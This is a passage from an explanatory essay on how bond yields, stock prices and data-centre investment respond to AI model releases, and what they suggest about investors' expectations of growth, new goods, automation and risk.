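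AI could also change the slope by changing who receives the income from growth. In Maresca's model, described in Marginal Revolution, AI automates most human labour, and the safe interest rate falls despite much faster growth. The historical slopes come from economies in which most people lived on wages, so they are little guide to whether that would happen.

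## How bond yields move when AI models are released

Economists have been able to observe how bond prices respond to news about AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Long-term real yields have tended to fall around major model releases, whereas the ordinary Ramsey rule predicts that good news about AI will raise them. Over the period as a whole, these yields have risen.

### Real yields in December 2026

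Ten-year American inflation-linked bonds yielded 2.91% on December 2, 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026), up from 1.6% at the end of 2022. Most of the increase is recent. The ordinary ten-year yield rose by 0.90 percentage points in the year to early December, according to calculations in *10-Year Treasury Yield History* (Vizer, MKViz, 2026). All of this rise came from the real yield, while investors' expected inflation fell. In September, *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) had also found that the real yield accounted for most of the rise since late February.

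Investors now expect the Federal Reserve to keep short-term rates higher. This change accounts for much of the 2026 rise in yields on US government bonds (Treasuries) in three models compared by the economist Tom Lawler (EconoTimes, *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise*, 2026). Government borrowing may also matter. Lustig argues in *America's Risky Debt* (2026) that investors no longer pay as much extra for the safety of Treasuries.

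The bonds that AI companies issue to pay for data centres also affect yields, because they compete with Treasuries for investors' money. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) expects this borrowing to be large and persistent, and Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) partly attributes the higher yields of early June to it. But the effect is strongest when investors see the two as close substitutes. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) notes that many big technology companies' borrowing costs have risen relative to the government's since autumn 2025, so their bonds are becoming less close substitutes for Treasuries.

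### Thirty releases

Many forces act on bond yields, so their level reveals little about what investors expect from AI. Andrews and Farboodi looked at how yields changed around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They followed yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, a period of about 12 weeks. They started before the release because some outsiders see models before the public does. For example, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release.

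On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and were still lower about six weeks after a model's release. Much of the fall came in the two or three weeks before the release. This is a small movement for the bond market. In November 2026, the ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% to 2.92% in ten days, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026).

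Sixteen of the 30 dates were in 2025, so many of the 12-week windows overlapped. When a day fell ten days after one release and five days before another, Andrews and Farboodi treated that day's change in yields as the sum of the typical effects at those two distances. This works well only if releases have similar effects.

They then checked how often chance would produce such a large change. In one test they picked random trading days, as many in each year as there were real releases, and repeated the calculation 5,000 times. For ten-year inflation-linked bonds, with a window of 15 trading days on either side of each date, random dates produced a change at least as extreme about 1% of the time (p = 0.01).

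Real release dates may not be random, since one laboratory may rush out a model in response to another's. A second test therefore kept the release dates fixed and shifted the whole series of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The p-value for the same bonds rose to 0.07. This test covers only releases up to July 7, 2025, because it requires a long run of data after the last release.

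Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases according to forecasts on Metaculus, a website where users predict future events. They used forecasts of when a single AI system will first pass a demanding set of tests in conversation, knowledge and robotics. The median forecast moved to an earlier date near the time of 17 releases and to a later date near the time of 13 others. The p-values in the table are corrected for testing many maturities at once.

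| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Forecast moved earlier | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Forecast moved earlier | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Forecast moved later | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Forecast moved later | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

There is good evidence that yields fell in the weeks close to releases that made general AI seem nearer, but weaker evidence that they stayed down for six weeks. A third test, which ranked releases by how far the forecast moved, gave a similar result. The more the forecast date moved earlier, the more real yields fell, with a correlation for ten-year bonds of 0.61 in the shorter window but only 0.22 in the longer one.

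A few unusual weeks could distort a sample this small. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude model four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three releases in turn. Yields still fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward, although the result was no longer statistically significant when they left out certain pairs or trios. The falls also remained after they adjusted for surprises in economic data, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

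Yields fell on good news about AI but, oddly, did not rise on bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest the bad news was not really bad. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 disappointing releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. However, that probability had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and could hardly rise further, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the earliest releases.

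### Slower growth or fewer catastrophes

In the simplest model of bond prices, where one typical saver represents everyone, yields fall if people expect slower growth, become less certain about growth, or see less chance that extinction or limitless abundance will make money worthless.

Andrews and Farboodi used inflation-linked bonds to calculate the real rates that investors were locking in for years more than a decade away. These rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release, with similar falls for all of those years. Greater uncertainty about growth would have lowered rates most for the most distant years, so it probably was not the main cause. With θ at 2, the fall implies that investors cut their forecast of annual growth by 0.049 points after a typical release. Alternatively, they may have cut their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points.

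Over 30 releases, these revisions add up to a fall of 1.47 points in expected growth or 2.93 points in annual risk. Both are hard to believe. Someone who in 2022 expected growth of 2% a year would now expect about 0.5%, despite three years of rapid progress in AI. For the risk to fall by 2.93 points, investors must have started with an annual risk at least that high, which amounts to a 59% chance of extinction or limitless abundance within 30 years. That risk alone would have pushed the real yield above its level of 1.6% at the end of 2022, unless something else was holding yields down.

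The totals are probably too large, because the windows overlap and some falls are counted more than once. Andrews and Farboodi also find the figures surprisingly large and consider the model's assumptions implausible.

A lower chance of extreme outcomes also can't fully explain the changes in yields. Ordinary and inflation-linked bonds would both be worthless after human extinction, so a smaller risk of it should raise both prices by the same proportion. But long-maturity ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked ones around the releases, so investors may also have lowered their forecasts of long-run inflation.

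### Why the pattern fits new goods but does not confirm them

Decker argued that AI could make a future dollar more valuable than a present one. If investors agreed, they would lend at lower real rates whenever AI seemed closer, which is the pattern Andrews and Farboodi found. Trammell's milder view is that new goods slow the fall in marginal utility without reversing it, in which case yields should still rise slightly.

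In the strong version with θ at 2, investors would have to raise their forecast for growth of the product range by only 0.049 points a year more than their forecast for growth of spending after each release. The number is the same as in the simple model, but here it reflects optimism about AI.

Nobody measured whether bond investors were thinking about new products. A release that hastens new medicines may also hasten the automation of office work, increase technology companies' profits and raise tax revenue. Any of these could move yields, and the Metaculus question does not distinguish between them.

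New goods also do not easily explain why real yields fell most at short maturities around the 17 releases that brought forecasts forward. People who expect wonderful products in 2040 have a reason to value money in 2040, but that does not explain why they would accept a lower return on a bond that repays them in two years. New goods could still explain why the rates for more distant years fell.

### Workers who fear automation

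A less cheerful explanation is that AI may shift wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares, while the people whose saving determines the price of safe bonds gain little or become poorer. In Caleb Maresca's 2026 model of this shift, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero.

Suppose a worker and a shareholder each consume 100 units today. The worker expects AI to reduce this to 80, and the shareholder expects it to rise to 300. Their average consumption would grow by 90%. But with θ at 1, the worker will value an extra unit 1.25 times as much later as now, so will lend even at a negative real rate. The shareholder would like to borrow from the worker and spend some of the coming wealth early. If lenders limit the shareholder's borrowing, or the shareholder fears a crash in share prices, the worker's saving will keep the interest rate low.

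According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution, yields in Maresca's model fall only modestly at every maturity, even if businesses adopt AI very quickly. That fits the small changes in yields around model releases better than a theory that predicts a collapse. But the prediction depends on who will receive the income from AI. In Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, households compete for that income by building up wealth, which raises interest rates instead.

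### Saving by the wealthy

Rich households save a larger share of their income than poor ones. If AI moves income from wages to profits, total saving may rise even if nobody is afraid of the future. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, models an economy in which the owners of capital value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it can buy. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is:

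r = ρ / (1 + aW)

W is the owners' wealth and a is the strength of their desire to hold it. Suppose ρ is 4% and aW is 1/3, so the interest rate is 3%. If the owners' wealth triples, aW rises to 1 and the rate falls to 2%.

In this model, the interest rate first rises because companies need money to build data centres and other AI capital. The economy reaches the state with low rates only if investors stay overoptimistic long enough to pay for the construction. If they become disappointed too early, share prices fall and the economy gradually returns to its starting state. In either case, workers' wages never fall below their starting level.

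Caballero interprets the fall in long-term yields around AI releases as a sign that investors expect the later state, when interest rates are low. This could explain lower rates for distant years. But the model predicts higher rates during the boom, so it does not explain why short-term real yields fell most around the releases that brought forecasts forward.

### Safer government debt

In the explanations so far, the interest rate on a perfectly safe loan falls. Treasury yields could also fall because the US government has become a safer borrower. Hanno Lustig makes this argument with Kung and Paron in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. When economic growth rises, tax revenue grows at least as fast as the economy, but most government spending does not. The economists cite the Congressional Budget Office, the official budget forecaster, which estimates that if productivity growth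 were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion on programmes such as Social Security and Medicare.

They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the government's $32 trillion debt and lower yields by 0.7 to 1 percentage point, after allowing for the rise in real interest rates that faster growth would normally cause. In an earlier sample of 17 AI releases, ten-year Treasury yields fell by 0.09 percentage points over 15 days. To explain that fall, investors would have needed to raise their growth forecasts by only about 0.01 percentage points a year per release, which is much more believable than the revisions in the simple model.

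The gain to bondholders depends on Congress, which could give away the extra revenue. Lustig and his co-authors point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 quickly used up the budget surpluses of the late 1990s.

Some evidence also counts against this explanation. If AI news made the government a safer borrower, insurance against an American default should become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price around the releases. They also found that when forecasts moved earlier, yields on the bonds of financially strong companies fell along with Treasury yields. If only the government had become safer, the gap should have widened. However, investors may have decided that AI would make some companies safer too, which would hide a change in the government's own risk.

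### Open and closed models

The 30 releases were almost all closed models, which users can reach only through the company that owns them. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that long-term yields fell around closed releases but rose around open-weight ones. The pattern was similar for Treasuries, corporate bonds and inflation-linked bonds. Since the two effects partly cancel, AI releases overall have probably lowered yields by less than the closed releases alone suggest.

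This is hard to reconcile with new goods as the main explanation. An open model should help people invent new products at least as much as an equally capable closed model, and competition should make those products cheaper.

The result fits Maresca's and Caballero's explanations better. An open model may spread the gains from AI more widely than a closed one, whose profits may go to a few shareholders. After an open release, investors might therefore expect ordinary households to become richer and save less, which would raise yields. But several of the open releases came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so investors may have been responding to news about competition between China and the United States.

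When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around the releases that brought forecasts forward, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

### Effects on the neutral rate

Yields include compensation for risk as well as the interest rates that investors expect. Christensen and Rudebusch tried to separate the two using four models of bond prices. They used the models to estimate the neutral rate for every trading day. This is the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, and they measured it as the average short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead.

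The study uses windows of only three days around each release, because a window of several weeks is much more likely to include unrelated news. The sample contains 26 releases up to September 2025. The table shows how much the neutral rate changed between its low point in 2020 or 2021 and the end of September 2025, averaged over the four models.

| Days included | Change in the neutral rate, percentage points |
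|---|---|
| All days | +1.16 |
| Around news about the federal budget | +0.23 |
| Around AI releases | −0.28 |
| Around Federal Reserve meetings | −0.23 |

The estimated rate fell by 0.23 to 0.35 points around AI releases, depending on the model. It fell by a similar amount around Fed meetings, so a fall of this size is not unique to AI news. Budget news explains about a fifth of the overall rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch regard the rest as a puzzle.

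Part of the fall in yields seems to come from lower compensation for risk. Based on the average daily changes that Christensen and Rudebusch report, the real yield for the period five to ten years ahead fell by about 0.63 percentage points in total around AI releases. Lower expected interest rates account for between a third and just over half of this fall. New goods would affect yields mainly through expected rates, so they don't explain the rest well.

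These figures measure only part of AI's effect on the neutral rate. A company may release a model on one day and announce plans to borrow billions of dollars for data centres on another. If the release lowers yields and the borrowing raises them, a study of release dates will record only the fall.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Each explanation implies a different pattern of saving and bond prices after good news about AI.

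| Explanation | Who saves more | US inflation-linked yields | Yields on safe corporate bonds | Safe bonds outside the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New goods | Households in general | Fall, mainly for distant years | Fall with Treasuries | Yields fall too |
| Fear of automation | Workers whose jobs are at risk | Fall modestly at all maturities | Fall, perhaps by less than Treasuries | Yields fall if workers there are also afraid |
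| Saving by the wealthy | Owners of capital | Rise at first, fall for distant years | Move with Treasuries | Yields fall later if the wealthy invest abroad |
| Safer US government debt | Nobody in particular | Fall | Stay the same or rise | Yields stay the same or rise |
| Slower expected growth | Households in general | Fall | Fall, perhaps by less than Treasuries | Yields fall if growth slows there too |

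The existing data do not clearly favour any of these explanations. Christensen and Rudebusch note that saving rates have not moved in a way that supports the main explanations for the fall in yields. The behaviour of corporate bonds is evidence against safer government debt being the only cause, and the large fall in short-maturity yields is evidence against both new goods and saving by the wealthy.

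Foreign bonds would provide a useful test. If yields on British inflation-linked bonds also fell around the same releases, the American budget would be an unlikely cause. Economists could also separate out the premium that investors pay for the convenience of owning Treasuries. NBER's *US Treasury Bonds and Trade Policy Uncertainty* describes how Viral Acharya and Toomas Laarits did this for a different question, by comparing Treasury yields with yields on equivalent investments built from inflation-linked bonds and contracts that pay out according to inflation. Lustig, Kung and Paron found that this premium rose very slightly around AI releases.

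Bank records could show who was saving more. If the increase came mostly from translators and programmers, the likely reason would be fear of automation. Caballero's explanation requires the increase to come from the rich. If people in secure jobs also saved more, they might be looking forward to new goods or expecting slower growth. Surveying them about their expected incomes would help distinguish these two reasons, because only the expectation of slower growth implies pessimism about income.

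The most direct test of the new-goods explanation would compare different kinds of AI news. A successful trial of an AI-designed drug that slowed ageing would offer the prospect of a treatment people cannot buy today. A cheaper system for processing insurance claims would mostly provide an existing service with fewer workers. Long-term real yields should fall more after the drug trial if investors were responding to new goods, and more after the release of the insurance system if they were responding to the threat to jobs.

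## What stock prices and AI investment reveal

Technology shares have moved much further than bond yields since ChatGPT appeared. Halperin roughly estimated in the 2025 Future of Life Institute interview that Nvidia's shares had risen about 1,000% since January 2023 and Microsoft's had doubled or tripled, while the 30-year real interest rate had risen by about one percentage point. A share price depends on both future profits and the interest rate used to discount them, and faster growth tends to raise both. The larger move in shares therefore doesn't necessarily mean that shareholders expect a transformation that bond investors have missed.

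### Why faster growth can lower share prices

A shareholder receives dividends, the part of its profits that a company pays out. Suppose dividends grow by 2% a year for ever and investors want a return of 5%. They will pay about $33 for a share that pays $1 in the coming year, because the dividend then brings them 3% and the rising share price brings the other 2%. In general:

price / dividend = 1 / (r − g)

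Here r is the return investors want and g is the growth rate of dividends. If we ignore risk and assume that dividends grow as fast as household spending, r equals ρ + θ(g − n), the interest rate from the Ramsey rule with new goods. The table sets ρ at 1% and θ at 2.

| Growth (g) | Growth of the product range (n) | Interest rate (r) | r − g | Price / dividend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 5% | 3% | 33 |
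| 3% | 0% | 7% | 4% | 25 |
| 3% | 1% | 5% | 2% | 50 |

Without new goods, an extra percentage point of growth raises the interest rate by two points, so share prices fall by a quarter relative to dividends. If the extra growth comes entirely from new goods, a future dollar stays as useful as before, so the interest rate remains at 5% and share prices rise by 50% relative to dividends. If investors expected AI to bring this kind of growth, we would therefore see high share prices alongside low interest rates.

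They do not prove it, because the result depends on θ. Without new goods, r − g equals ρ + (θ − 1)g, so faster growth lowers share prices only if θ is above 1. If θ is 1, the ratio stays at 100 whatever the growth rate. If θ is 0.75, raising growth from 2% to 3% doubles the ratio from 200 to 400 but raises the interest rate by only 0.75 percentage points. Financial economists mostly favour a θ below 1, which can explain rising share prices and fairly low rates without new goods. Chow and colleagues cite a study of mortgage borrowers that puts θ at about 10. At that value, the same rise in growth would cut share prices by about a third.

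For small changes in growth, we can partly avoid this dispute by using the historical relationship between expected growth and real rates. In the 2023 draft, an extra point of expected growth went with a real rate about 0.53 points higher. If that relationship held, an extra point of growth would lower r − g by 0.47 points and raise a ratio of 33 to about 40. The calculation works whether the relationship reflects a low θ or a high θ offset by new goods, but it assumes that AI brings the same mix of new and old goods as past growth.

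The effects are much larger if growth is 30%. With θ at 2 and no new goods, the interest rate would be 61%, and shares would sell for only about three times their dividends. To keep the price-dividend ratio at 33, new goods would have to supply 14 of the 30 percentage points of growth, and the interest rate would still be 33%. High share prices therefore require a much smaller contribution from new goods than low interest rates do.

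Share prices are also hard to interpret because extinction would make shares worthless, so hopes and fears about AI push their prices in opposite directions, whereas both raise interest rates. Profits from AI may also go to people who do not own listed shares. Chow and colleagues point out that a private company might develop transformative AI, a government might nationalise the developer, or the developer might give away its profits above some limit, as OpenAI once promised to do.

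Comparing companies' share prices can be more useful than looking at the whole market. Halperin describes how Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, compared the share prices of metal producers to work out which metal went into the hydrogen bomb. Halperin thinks it was lithium. Alchian's superiors knew the answer and made him burn his draft. Halperin warns against relying on such anecdotes, but this one illustrates what share prices can reveal. Investors had worked out who would profit from the bomb, though the prices didn't show whether it made anyone better off.

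### How much of the value reaches shareholders

An invention can do a great deal of good and earn its owner very little. Suppose a company finds a way to make a $10 lamp for $8. If it has no competitors, it can keep charging $10 and take the whole saving as profit. If rivals copy the method, the price will fall towards $8 and buyers will gain instead.

William Nordhaus estimated how American companies and their customers divided such gains in the second half of the twentieth century. He calculated how much profits should rise and prices should fall if innovators kept a given share of each cost saving, then compared this with data on productivity, prices and profits. He concluded that innovators kept only about 3% of the total benefit. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he added estimates for major industries and reached the same conclusion. NBER's *Who Gains from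 Innovation?* suggests that part of the dot-com bubble may have arisen because investors overestimated this share.

The 3% covers only profit above the ordinary return on capital. A data centre's owner could therefore earn an ordinary return even if competition passed nearly all the benefits of AI to customers. But a company whose shares are worth far more than its equipment must earn more than the ordinary return to justify its share price.

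If AI brought benefits worth $1 trillion a year and innovators kept 3%, their extra profits would be $30 billion. If they kept 30%, their extra profits would be $300 billion, even though the total benefits would be the same. Expected profits could therefore rise tenfold simply because investors expect less competition. Rapidly falling AI prices and the surveys of chatbot users both suggest that customers are getting much of the benefit so far.

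Nordhaus's estimate is more than 20 years old, and companies may now keep more of the gains from innovation. A search engine or social network that already has most of the users can be hard to displace, even when its technology is easy to copy. *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (Axios, 2026) reports that corporate profits rose from 7.2% of American gross domestic income in 1980 to 11.7% in the third quarter of 2025, while employees' pay and benefits fell from 58% to 51.4%. That shift would have raised profits by more than 60% even if the economy had not grown. In September, the economist Gregory Daco told Fortune (2026) that large firms had been the first to gain from earlier technological revolutions, such as the railways, while smaller ones faced rising costs and higher interest rates.

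Some of the profits from AI will come at the expense of other firms. Suppose a new chatbot is slightly better than a rival that earns $10 billion a year, and all of the rival's customers switch. The winner's profits rise by $10 billion, although users may value the improvement at only $100 million. The American stock market hardly moves if both companies are listed on it, but rises if the loser is private or foreign.

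Profits can also come at workers' expense. If a publisher spends $9 million a year on translators, replaces them with AI that costs $3 million a year, and keeps its prices the same, it adds $6 million to its annual profit. Its readers get the same books, so any wider benefit depends on what the translators do next.

### What AI investment implies about growth

Spending on data centres is another clue to expectations, since a company that builds too many will lose its own money. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and as of May 2026 it was expected to reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. The 2026 figure equals about 2.4% of American GDP, compared with about 1.5% for telecommunications investment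 at its peak in the late 1990s.

Wachter and Wachter reason that a company will keep adding equipment until the last dollar spent just covers its cost. They assume that investors want a 15% return and that a quarter of the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so each dollar of equipment must earn 40 cents a year. If AI equipment becomes twice as productive, companies can install twice as much before the last dollar earns less than that. How much more equipment companies want therefore shows how much more productive they think it has become.

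Spending of $155 billion in 2022 would have been just enough to maintain about $620 billion of equipment. The five companies' spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2.45 trillion. In the model, about $1.4 trillion of this replaces old equipment, and the rest expands the stock to about $1.67 trillion, or 2.7 times its original size. The companies are therefore behaving as though productivity in the AI sector had risen 2.7-fold. This estimate does not depend on the assumed 15% required return, which affects the stock of equipment by the same proportion before and after the expansion.

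Because AI started at about 3% of the economy, this first boom adds only about 5% to GDP. Wachter and Wachter then suppose that 2029 and 2030 each have a 50% chance of another boom of the same size.

| Further booms | Probability | Added to GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% |

Only the first row comes from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chance because it represents maximum uncertainty, so the other two rows are scenarios rather than evidence of what companies expect. Even with two further booms, AI adds an average of 8.3% a year to growth over seven years, far below the 30% that Chow and colleagues call transformative.

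Some AI executives have predicted more than this. Elon Musk said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double within five or six years. Wachter and Wachter treat the AI systems described by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as equivalent to 300 million extra workers, and calculate that this would require about three further booms.

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to infer what investors expect after 2030. In May 2026, the companies in the S&P 500 index of large American firms were worth about 94 times their annual dividends, a dividend return of 1.06%. A 30-year real interest rate of 2.7% plus 5% for the risk of owning shares gives a required return of about 8%. The price formula above then implies that investors expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. Matching this growth requires a 4% annual chance of another boom.

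The 7% is based on the assumption that investors want an extra 5% return for the risk of owning shares. If they want only 3%, the implied growth falls below 5%. Companies also return money by buying back their own shares. If buybacks came to 1.5% of the market's value each year, total payouts would need to grow by only about 5% a year, even if investors want the full 5% extra return.

If investors expected both dividends and household spending to grow by 7% a year, the ordinary Ramsey rule, with θ at 2 and ρ at 1%, would give a real interest rate of 15%. To explain the actual rate of 2.7%, the product range would have to grow by about 6% a year. But dividends could outgrow household spending for decades if AI moved income from wages to profits. The same share prices and interest rates could therefore reflect expectations of new goods or of a shift in income towards shareholders.

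Uncertainty could also keep interest rates low. In a version of Wachter and Wachter's model with θ equal to 1 and a separate parameter for risk aversion, the possibility of AI booms raises the safe interest rate by only about half a percentage point, because cautious investors give most weight to futures without a boom. The extra return on shares rises by as much as three points. Faster growth would also make government debt safer, which could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in American bond yields. Bond yields could therefore rise little even if AI investment is very large.

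The spending data reflect managers' beliefs, which can be wrong. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers needed. Competing companies may also build too much in total if each expects to win. To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor, and still found implied productivity gains from 2-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle.

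Other errors could make the estimate too high or too low. In their slides, Wachter and Wachter calculate that the implied gain would be 3.4-fold to 5-fold if companies expanded mostly near the end of the period, as actual spending suggests. But if some of the equipment is meant for booms that have not happened yet, the gain so far is smaller.

An investment can also disappoint its owners and still benefit everyone else. American income per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910, when companies were building most of the country's railway track. The track reached 254,000 miles in 1916 but fell to about 93,000 by 2020. Wachter and Wachter note that most of the abandonment came decades after the boom, as cars and motorways replaced railways.

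Even an accurate estimate would measure AI's output only at market prices. A data centre that earns $1 billion a year is worth the same to its owner whether it is used to target advertisements or design antibiotics. Capital spending therefore cannot show how much of the expected growth would come from new goods, or how much better people's lives would be.

### AI shares as insurance

Investors might pay high prices for AI shares because they fear AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models households that buy these shares as insurance against losing income to machines. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the paper's outline and preface, and AI agents generated almost everything else. He reports that one proposition, about when households would try to stop AI development, is wrong as written, but the model's share prices do not depend on it.

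In the model, a singularity, here meaning a sudden and dramatic improvement in AI, has a small chance of happening each year. If one happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but ordinary households' share of it halves, so they consume 25% less. AI companies' dividends more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%. With θ at 4, an extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to these households as before. AI shares pay out most when households most need the money, so households will pay extra for them.

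The table shows the resulting ratios of price to dividend.

| Annual chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, if a fifth of singularities cause extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

The insurance is only partial because founders and early investors own much of the most valuable equity, and some of the companies that will displace workers do not exist yet. If households could buy a stake in all these companies, they could protect themselves fully, and most of the extra value of listed AI shares would disappear.

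Chen compares these results with the Nasdaq, a stock index with many technology companies, which has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. This is weak support, as the paper acknowledges, because the Nasdaq includes many companies that have little to do with AI, and part of its rise reflects higher profits. The model's price ratios are also unrealistically low, far below the S&P 500's 94, mainly because its assumptions imply a safe interest rate of nearly 13% even without a singularity. The model is therefore more useful for showing the direction of the effect than its size.

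In Chen's model, a singularity sharply raises the price of AI shares but leaves most people poorer. A 1% annual chance of a singularity without extinction would also lower the safe interest rate by about 2.4 percentage points, because frightened households would want to save in bonds as well as AI shares. Expensive AI shares and low interest rates could therefore result from fear of AI as easily as from hope for new goods.

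AI share prices can also fall when households' prospects improve. In one of Chen's examples, total consumption rises tenfold, but ordinary households' consumption halves. If the government taxed the AI owners' consumption at 30% and gave the revenue to ordinary households, those households would instead consume 3.5 times as much as before, even if 27% of the revenue were wasted. Households that expected such a tax would have less need for AI shares as insurance, so they would pay less for them.
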